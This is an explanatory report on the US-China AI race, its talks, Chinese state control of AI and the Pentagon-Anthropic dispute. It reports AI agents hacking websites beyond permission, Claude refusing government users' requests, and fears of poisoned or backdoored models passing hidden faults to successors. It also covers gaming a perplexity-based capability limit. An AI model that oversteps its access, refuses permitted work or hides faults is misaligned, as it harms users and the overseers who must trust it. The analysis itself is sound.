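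Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The three compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the model, it corresponds to an enmity of 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues left values above 1 out of their calculations, because a team with such a value would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

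Wang, who bought the "AI War" advertisement in 2025, is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He appears both to want to win the race and to fear the result.

### Does a long lead help the two sides to agree?

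Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would make the world safer. He said the United States could use part of that lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Anthropic makes a similar claim in *2028*, where democracies with a lead of a year or two use the time to bargain with Beijing.

The model gives this some support. Suppose the two teams with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25 agree to take every precaution. The leader still wins, and the runner-up's outcome is worth 0.75 instead of 0.6, so both gain. But the runner-up could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win, which would be worth almost 0.8. It would therefore gain about 0.05 by cheating, and in general this gain is the enmity minus the lead. A longer lead makes an agreement easier to keep. At an enmity of 1, however,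 the runner-up gains nothing from the agreement and almost 0.8 from breaking it, so only a very long lead would help.

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says Trump's confidence that America is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI. This explains why the country that is ahead might be willing to talk, but not why the one behind would make concessions. Peter Salib thinks China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second.

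Rendall and colleagues also object to other parts of Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that an American government would use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration wants dominance and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They also warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

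On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Three days later Xi met Trump anyway, and the two reached an understanding about military AI. This moderate pressure has not ended the talks, but China has not agreed to anything that would slow its companies down.

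### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings mostly produced trade arrangements, but also an agreement to communicate better about AI risks.

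The AI talks grew out of the trade talks. China's commerce ministry said officials held the first AI dialogue during the eighth round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. Because the same people negotiate tariffs and AI risk, either side could offer cooperation on one in exchange for concessions on the other. That may keep the AI talks going while trade relations are good and endanger them when they are not.

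At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular AI Dialogue on risks and benefits. They reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). CBS News reported that the White House also announced that the leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington would assure Beijing that a similar break-in to Chinese infrastructure by American AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A telephone line between the two governments would help, provided that each side knew when to call. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, told AFP that the important questions were who would answer and whether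 the text defined an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash.

The channel slows neither country, which is probably why both accepted it. In the model's terms, it might reduce enmity a little by preventing misunderstandings, but it does nothing about the incentive to skip precautions.

After the talks in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and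 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The governments would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement to require.

Those details matter because armies want AI partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army hopes to use it to decide and act faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a target every few seconds has little control over the decision.

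Trump's wider position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

The next round of the AI Dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have announced any result by early December, and it is unclear whether the dialogue took place. An Associated Press account of US-China relations on 1 December, carried by WPXI, mentioned trade agreements,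 chip restrictions and the coming meeting in Miami, but no AI talks. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Proposals to slow down

American AI companies have gone further on safety than their government, at least on paper. In November 2026 Amodei followed his September call for a slowdown with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

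The waiting period addresses the greatest danger in the race, because an AI model with hidden faults could pass them on to its successors. But two 60-day waits a year could, at worst, use up the American lead within two years, and 90-day waits would do so in a third less time. Amodei proposes tightening chip controls to hold China back at the same time. In the model of the race, this protects the lead but may raise enmity, which could make a later agreement harder.

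On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested defining the limit by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores mean better predictions.

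A waiting period that both countries observed would roughly preserve the gap between them, while a ceiling would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. Beijing is therefore likely to prefer a ceiling, and a president who promises to keep America ahead is likely to prefer a waiting period.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Developers could use that training to make a model much better at programming or hacking while keeping its text prediction below the limit.

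Some members of Congress want binding restrictions. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed principles for a treaty in December. Representative Yassamin Ansari, also a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

### How each side could check the other

An agreement to slow down has to deal with cheating. In the model, a team with an enmity of 0.25 that is 0.2 behind has little to gain by cheating, so even occasional inspections might deter it. A team with an enmity of 1 has much to gain, so its rival would want to inspect everything. Inspections are therefore most needed between hostile countries, which are the least likely to allow them.

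Chips are the easiest thing to inspect. Few companies can make advanced ones, and large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. But a data centre training a forbidden model can look much the same from outside as one running a permitted model for customers, so inspectors would need access to the owner's software or records. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so an agreement between two governments would not cover every relevant building.

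Limits on chips would also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence will eventually be possible on widely available hardware. A limit that was strict when signed might permit a dangerous model a few years later.

Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to check between countries, because only people inside a laboratory know whether its researchers are using the new model. Evaluators inside the laboratories would solve this within one country. Using them in both countries would mean letting Chinese inspectors into Anthropic and American ones into Alibaba, only months after US security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale. A neutral agency might be more acceptable. Some writers have proposed one, or a single international project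 like the one in the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, and Rendall and colleagues see some of the same obstacles today.

The military pledge may be the hardest to verify. Two drones could look identical and carry the same chips, but only one might need an officer's approval to fire. An inspector who looked only at the drones could not tell which one.

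Inspections could also do harm by revealing how capable each side is, which in the model can tempt a close follower to take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy reduces this danger but makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Inspectors could avoid some of the problem by reporting only whether a laboratory had followed the rules, not how capable its models were.

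Some cooperation doesn't depend on inspections. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed where other plans fail, because it raises the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first will know how to control it. A government that learned how to control its AI would have good reason to do so, since the AI would otherwise endanger that government too. The two sides would have to choose subjects carefully, because some techniques that make a model obey its developers also make it more useful to an army. Methods for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon are a safer first subject, and they fall within what Bessent said he wanted to exchange in November.

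## How does the Chinese state control AI and people?

The argument for an American lead rests on how China's rulers treat their own companies and citizens. Amodei worries that AI could in the future replace the officers and informers an autocrat needs, but the Chinese state already compels companies, watches citizens and directs speech without an effective independent check. The lack of a check matters most, because every government compels and watches people to some extent.

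### What companies owe the state

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law". According to *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, the law does not name the agencies it covers but makes clear that they support Party rule. Article 41 of the later *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), as published by China Daily, obliges telecoms, internet and delivery companies to help state security officers investigating espionage.

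Article 7 requires companies to help Chinese intelligence agencies, but it doesn't show how often the agencies use that power, so it doesn't prove that every Chinese company spies for Beijing, as American politicians often claim. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court also ruled on what Beijing could do, without evidence that it had done it. The case concerned the law that told TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market. Congress had found that ByteDance must assist Chinese intelligence work and that Beijing has the power to reach the company's private data. The justices upheld the law "even if China has not yet leveraged" that relationship to get Americans' data, in a passage quoted in Carolina Journal's *Supreme Court upholds federal TikTok ban taking effect Sunday*.

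Chinese officials reply that the duty applies only "in accordance with the law", but companies have no independent judge to enforce that limit. Chinese companies and citizens can sue government agencies, and they sometimes win ordinary cases, but the Party leads the courts. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges to resist judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. No Chinese company is known to have gone to court to resist an intelligence request.

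### Directors, shares and passports

The Party also has people inside companies. China's Company Law requires firms to let Party organisations operate, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more Party members work. In many private firms the branch does little more than hold meetings and study sessions, so having one is weak evidence that the Party runs the company.

State shareholdings give officials a more definite role. In January 2023 a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). People familiar with the deal said the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. The subsidiary also appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official.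 Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next* reports that a state-linked fund has the right to nominate one of three directors at a ByteDance unit. Weibo's 2021 Hong Kong listing document (HKEXnews) shows that its main operating company also has a 1 per cent shareholder.

A state investor that appoints one of three directors can be outvoted, and it is often unclear what rights come with the state's shares. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for a board seat and the right to review content. But these stakes are mostly in businesses that publish videos and posts, so they are better evidence of state control over media than over how engineers train models.

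The newest controls restrict travel by AI engineers. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times). China had long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned firms this way, but rarely people at private companies. Officials decide who needs approval by how important the person is to the country, regardless of rank. By September, some spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the rules cover.

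Since 15 September, a published regulation has let the government stop citizens from leaving China if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers national, industrial or technological security, according to the National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026). The regulation sets no length for a ban. ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) reports that officials may also keep a ban secret from the person if telling them could affect national security or a criminal case. The CAC said the rules were aimed at illegal activity and would not trouble ordinary travellers, but Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said national security now has such a broad meaning that people could easily face a ban without even the basic protections in the text.

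The case of Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore, suggests that Chinese officials will try to control AI companies even after they leave the country. Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of its founders from leaving China during the investigation.

### Where companies can push back

Chinese companies can bargain with the state. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. In 2021 Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, began to share such data.

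Shen and Kessler (2024), in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, date the crackdown on technology companies from 2020, when officials stopped Ant's share sale after its founder, Jack Ma, made remarks that Xi considered too dismissive. They put the fall in the value of China's big technology companies at $1.1 trillion. Regulators also had ordinary financial reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of loans with little of its own money at risk. But a company in that position cannot tell whether it is being punished for its lending or for its founder's speech, and it cannot ask an independent court to decide. Xi included Ma in a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, so even a famous punishment can end when the leadership wants something from business.

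AI companies won concessions on China's 2023 rules for generative AI. The April draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and required a safety review for every model. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that the final version dropped the fines, limited the reviews to services for the public, and called for companies to take effective measures rather than guarantee results.

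### Commercial models in the army

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion" explicitly channels commercial AI models into military and intelligence work. In his statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he also asked for tighter chip controls, which would benefit Anthropic.

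There is independent evidence that the army uses such models. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI. This doesn't show that anyone forced DeepSeek to help, because any arms maker can download its published weights. Chinese military researchers had earlier built a tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama model without Meta's agreement. Open weights make compulsion less necessary, and therefore harder to detect. The state clearly has the legal power to compel a company, but the public record contains few examples of it using that power to obtain a model.

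### Approval before release

Control of speech is much better documented, because the rules are public and anyone can question a chatbot. Article 4 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Companies must also explain their training data to inspectors. If a company finds a user doing something illegal, it must act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities.

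The government's 2024 technical guidance, TC260-003, sets out a test of which questions a model refuses. A company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail.

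By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. China's generative AI measures do not cover models that a company or university uses without offering them to the public. Article 21 of the measures refers offenders to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which sets fines (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2025). Regulators can also suspend a service.

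### What Chinese models refuse to say

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, with many of the topics taken from posts, reports and Wikipedia pages that Chinese censors had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

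A model might refuse a request because it is cautious in general or knows little about the subject. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but it counted as refusals some replies in which a model said it did not know the person. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the country in each request. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) and four American ones, all in English.

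| Where the request was set | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| Foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| Invented country | 29% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent a user with the same request in China to official channels. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests about organising than requests about opinion. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42 per cent of requests that merely criticised it.

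When requests are in Chinese rather than English, the gap in refusal rates between those set in China and those set abroad shrinks from 62 points to about 20. This is partly because the models gave vague or redirected answers 23 per cent of the time in Chinese, against 2 per cent in English. Counting only outright refusals therefore understates the censorship Chinese users face.

Neither team could prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's test, was released before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also came out of a university, and either fact could explain its low refusal rate. The American models' 23 per cent shows that some caution about Chinese politics has other causes. The state can also shape a model without giving its maker any orders. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*,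 reports that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when people ask in Chinese, and links this to state media in their training data. Still, published rules require refusals, regulators test for them, and the models refuse most where the rules say they should. Regulation is by far the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

### The platform in Xinjiang

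China has used surveillance technology most harshly in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. From about 2016, police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch worked with a German security company to reverse-engineer the phone app that officials used to send data to the platform and receive instructions from it.

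The app used simple rules that did not need advanced AI. Officials entered details such as a person's blood type, car and religious habits, and the platform flagged people for investigation if, for instance, they drove a car registered to someone else. It singled out 36 types of people for attention, and the warning signs included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and rarely talking to neighbours. Officers also checked people's phones for any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp.

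A leaked police bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 as part of the *China Cables*, records that the platform named 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. Within days, officials had detained just over two-thirds of the people the platform flagged. No court had convicted those sent to the camps of any crime.

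Human Rights Watch later obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from the Aksu area. The platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. A researcher who called the number reached the woman's sister.

Chinese officials called the leaked documents fabrications. They describe the camps as vocational centres for countering extremism and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The leaks, the app and former detainees' accounts agree, so the evidence for 2017 and 2018 is very strong. Much less is known about how police use the platform now.

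### No single score

China has no national "social credit" score that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour, though many Westerners believe it does. The name covers separate sets of records, most of which concern whether companies follow regulations. The best-known penalty is a ban on buying plane tickets or seats on fast trains, which applies to people the Supreme People's Court has blacklisted for not obeying court judgments, usually orders to pay a debt. A few cities, such as Rongcheng, tried giving residents points, and Ant ran a commercial score called Sesame Credit, which people often mistook for a government one. In December 2020 the central government told local officials to stop inventing penalties that had no basis in law.

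The error matters because it leads people to worry about the wrong danger. In Kashgar in 2017, the danger was a police officer at the door, and people had no score they could look up or improve.

### Language models as censors and informers

Older censorship software looks for banned words, so people get round it with puns and hints. A language model can recognise the meaning. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples that someone in China had assembled to help a language model find sensitive posts on subjects including corruption, rural poverty, labour disputes and Taiwan. The most recent entries were from December 2024. The file did not identify its owner, but it described its purpose as "public opinion work", a phrase Chinese officials use for censorship and propaganda.

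OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built the system, and it gains from the impression that Chinese AI is dangerous. These cases are evidence that people working for the state, or hoping to, want such tools, but not yet that the tools are in use across the country.

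Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left up a great deal of harsh criticism of officials and mostly removed posts that might lead people to act together. But nobody can rely on that tolerance. In 2020 a court sentenced the property developer Ren Zhiqiang to 18 years in prison for corruption, months after he wrote an essay that seemed to call Xi a clown.

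### A yardstick

Five features of this system can serve as a test of any government's conduct, including that of the United States.

1. **A duty to serve the state.** The laws are public and their wording is broad. Evidence of how often agencies use them on AI companies is thin.
2. **Punishment for refusal, without independent courts.** The courts' dependence on the Party is beyond dispute. Ant and Manus show what officials can do to a company that displeases them, but few open refusals are on record, perhaps because companies know better than to try.
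3. **State approval of speech.** This has the strongest support for AI, from published rules, registration figures and measured refusals, although companies differ widely in how strictly they censor.
4. **Watching people for loyalty.** The proof is overwhelming for Xinjiang in 2017 and 2018, and weaker for other regions and for today's language models.
5. **No safe public criticism.** People do criticise officials, often without consequences. Well-documented cases show that the leadership can withdraw this tolerance at any time, and that organising is riskier than complaining.

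## What has the US government done to AI companies?

In 2026 the Trump administration shut Anthropic out of military work after the company refused a contract term, and it intervened in American companies' releases of the most advanced models. Two courts have ruled on the Anthropic case, with opposite results. Much less is public about the controls on releases.

### A contract with two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of their dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin, who had emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides.

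Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but the terms always banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these bans at the time. Its security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

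In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". This term would let the Pentagon use Claude for any legal purpose, even if Anthropic objected. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the administration now calls him the secretary of war), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

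The Pentagon argues that Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and that a company should not add its own limits. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that he found their concerns "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and no supplier would hold a veto over his department.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, though better models could make that argument obsolete. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so limiting surveillance to "lawful" uses would be too weak. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

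The two sides also disagree about how much control Anthropic wanted. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders expected the Pentagon to phone them for permission if it ever needed an exception to a ban. That requirement would be a serious burden in the middle of a battle, but it would apply only to the two banned uses, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other say in operations.

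### The directives of 27 February

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies put defence orders first. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

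Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

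Hegseth went further a little over an hour later, ordering his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declaring that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to impose it.

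The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them. The company estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in force.

### Two laws, two designations

On Tuesday 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two separate laws, which differ in whom they cover and what they forbid.

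| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What makes them one | They may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | They may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" certain information technology |
| What the designation forbids | Anthropic may not supply products for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Pentagon staff may not use Claude, and contractors may not use it in their Pentagon work |
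| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Neither designation stops the rest of the government from buying Claude, or stops defence contractors from using it for unrelated business. But it is not always clear which business is unrelated. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether a contractor may keep an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude if the system indirectly supports its Pentagon work. Some contractors may drop Anthropic completely to be safe, so a narrow legal ban could have some of the effect of Hegseth's much wider one.

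Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon had the right to let the contract lapse. The Pentagon said it went further partly because it also receives Claude through other companies' products. The main example is Maven, a system for organising intelligence run by the software company Palantir. Ending Anthropic's own contract would not necessarily remove Claude from Maven. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but observed that the official justification never mentioned subcontractors and that ordinary purchasing rules already offer ways to exclude them.

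That justification was a four-page memo that Michael finished on 2 March, the Monday after Hegseth ordered the designation. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its lines. He called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic had taken the dispute to the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

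Two Anthropic officials replied in sworn statements that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. Both officials had a stake in the outcome, but the government offered no evidence against their statements and dropped the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

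This narrower fear has some basis, because a hidden fault might survive testing. The government conceded that the same is true of every company's models, which left only its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic in particular. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Judge Lin: illegal retaliation

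Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from enforcing Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The Pentagon could still switch suppliers by lawful means. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on four of its five claims.

The most important finding was retaliation. Under the First Amendment, a company that says the government punished it for speaking must show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

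Lin found the motive in the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin answered that the two bans had been in force for two years without trouble, and that nobody in the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk in writing until the dispute became public.

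Some of this evidence also suggests that the government objected to the contract itself. Trump also complained in his post that Anthropic was trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service, and Michael blamed the contract terms in his memo before he mentioned the press. The government probably had both motives. Its objection to the contract term could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it is a poor explanation for an order to agencies that have nothing to do with war, or for a boycott by every military supplier.

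Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it announced the punishment before showing the company its reasons. Hegseth had skipped steps that section 3252 and the Pentagon's own rules require. He had to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin held that the law was about covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms.

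Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no authority at all to issue his directive. Lin ruled that the company had not done enough to show this. During the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, argued against the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review, but said Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good argument for refusing to buy from such a supplier, but it doesn't show that the supplier is a saboteur, which was the question under section 3252.

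### The D.C. Circuit: a lawful exclusion

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In a four-page order quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's directive.

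At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September she and Judge Gregory Katsas, both Trump appointees, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented.

The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas read it to cover any supplier that arranges how its product works. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so by this definition it manipulates Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but its motive did not matter under the law. They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion, because section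 3252, unlike section 4713, requires an adversary.

Katsas thought the Pentagon had reason to worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The example in Lin's ruling is weaker than that. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Lin, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

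The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than take milder measures, such as checking every Pentagon system for Claude one by one. They doubted that the label had done Anthropic much harm, since investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion by then. They also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

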